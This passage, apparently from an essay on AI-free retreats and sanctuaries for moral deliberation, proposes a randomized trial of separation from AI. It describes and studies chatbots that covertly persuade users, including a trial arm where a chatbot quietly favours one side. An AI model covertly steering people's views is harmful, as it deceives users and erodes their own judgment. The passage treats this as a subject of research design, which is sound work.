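If a group does all this well and reaches a surprising moral conclusion, everyone else still has to decide how to respond. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the group reasoned well or talked itself into the conclusion. One commenter on Christiano's proposal feared a future in which small groups whose members trust one another can still deliberate, but suspicion prevents them from sharing what they have learned with others.

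Christiano mentions two ways for separated groups to rebuild trust: sharing details of their history, or joining new communities whose origins both sides can check. A sanctuary could do the first by publishing its records, including the arguments that failed and the members who were never convinced, so that readers could follow the reasoning themselves. People can accept measurements from an expert without understanding them, but not moral conclusions. Someone who adopts the group's view only because the group was free of AI has given up her own judgment, just as she would by adopting a chatbot's view.

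The Irish assembly is an encouraging precedent. In April 2017, 64 percent of its voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The public then had its own long debate, and a year later 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Members went home between weekend meetings, so they remained ordinary citizens, and the assembly could only recommend changes. A group returning after twenty years apart would have a harder time persuading the public. It should have no more authority than the assembly did, since the people who stayed behind never agreed to let it decide for them. But its advice would then have to compete with whatever everyone else was hearing from AI systems.

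### Retreats and permanent communities

A permanent community is the only way to raise people who have never relied on AI, and perhaps the only protection against an influence that builds up over decades. It also suffers most from every difficulty above. Its members are the least typical, their knowledge becomes more outdated each year, and leaving gets harder as they lose touch with employers and friends.

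A retreat of a few weeks or months avoids most of this. More kinds of people could go, and they could test their conclusions afterwards against what they had missed. But it may be too short for old influence to wear off. The effect of one AI conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved roughly every two to four months, so between 50 and 70 percent would remain after an eight-week retreat, and between 2 and 13 percent after a year. If it faded faster at the start, as most forgetting does, less would remain after the short retreat. Habits formed over years could take much longer to fade, but nobody has measured this.

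Retreats seem the better place to begin, because they require less and people can stop if they don't help. Simpler measures might also provide some of the benefit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.83 points. They argued back more and found it colder and more manipulative. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated has not had this effect in earlier research. However, someone honest has to give a warning about intent, and a hidden persuader would not give one.

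### A trial of separation

No experiment has tested whether time away from AI improves moral judgment. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject of their eight-week experiment partly because few people cared much about it, which should have made opinions easier to move. A trial about moral reflection could likewise use a question on which people's views are unsettled, such as how much more we owe to relatives than to strangers.

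Organisers would invite 800 people by lottery and give them all the same chatbot for four weeks. For half of them, chosen at random, it would quietly favour one side of the question. (Participants would have to agree in advance to possible deception and hear the truth at the end.) The organisers would then divide everyone into groups of ten and assign the groups at random to one of four conditions for eight weeks:

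| | With a chatbot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| At a retreat | 200 people | 200 people |
| At home, with weekly meetings | 200 people | 200 people |

All the groups would discuss the same questions and have the same books, and from this point the chatbot would be an ordinary one. The four conditions are necessary because a retreat offers quiet, company and time as well as freedom from AI. If people at the retreat did equally well with and without the chatbot, we would have no reason to credit the separation from AI. If people who gave up AI at home did as well as those who gave it up at the retreat, building a sanctuary would be unnecessary.

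Measuring judgment is the difficult part, because the organisers can't mark people on whether they reach the right moral answer. They could instead test whether participants:

- catch the same false statistic as often when it supports their view as when it opposes it;
- give consistent answers when a moral problem is reworded;
- can state an opponent's case in a way that the opponent accepts;
- make accurate predictions about questions that events will settle within a year.

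A year later, participants would read the best objections to their conclusions and say whether they had changed their minds. A change would not count against them if they could explain which objection had persuaded them.

The trial could also test whether AI influences people second-hand, through other people. Some AI-free groups would contain only people who had used the ordinary chatbot in the first four weeks, while others would include two who had used the slanted one. If the other eight members drifted towards the slant, the organisers could measure how much influence the two had passed on.

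A trial this size could find only fairly large effects. Members of a group influence one another, so they give less information than the same number of separate people. If 5 percent of the variation in scores lay between groups, comparing the 400 people who had a chatbot with the 400 who did not would reliably detect a difference of about:

4 × √((1 + 9 × 0.05) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

That is smaller than the effect of the single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment (0.36) but seven times the effect of their eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). Testing everyone at the start as well would let the trial detect somewhat smaller differences. At $200 a day for each person's room, food and lost wages, the retreats would cost about $4.5 million. This would be a small price for learning whether a short separation helps, but the trial would not show how it affects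 people who had confided in AI since childhood. To study them, researchers would need to start following children now, including some whose communities already keep AI away from them.
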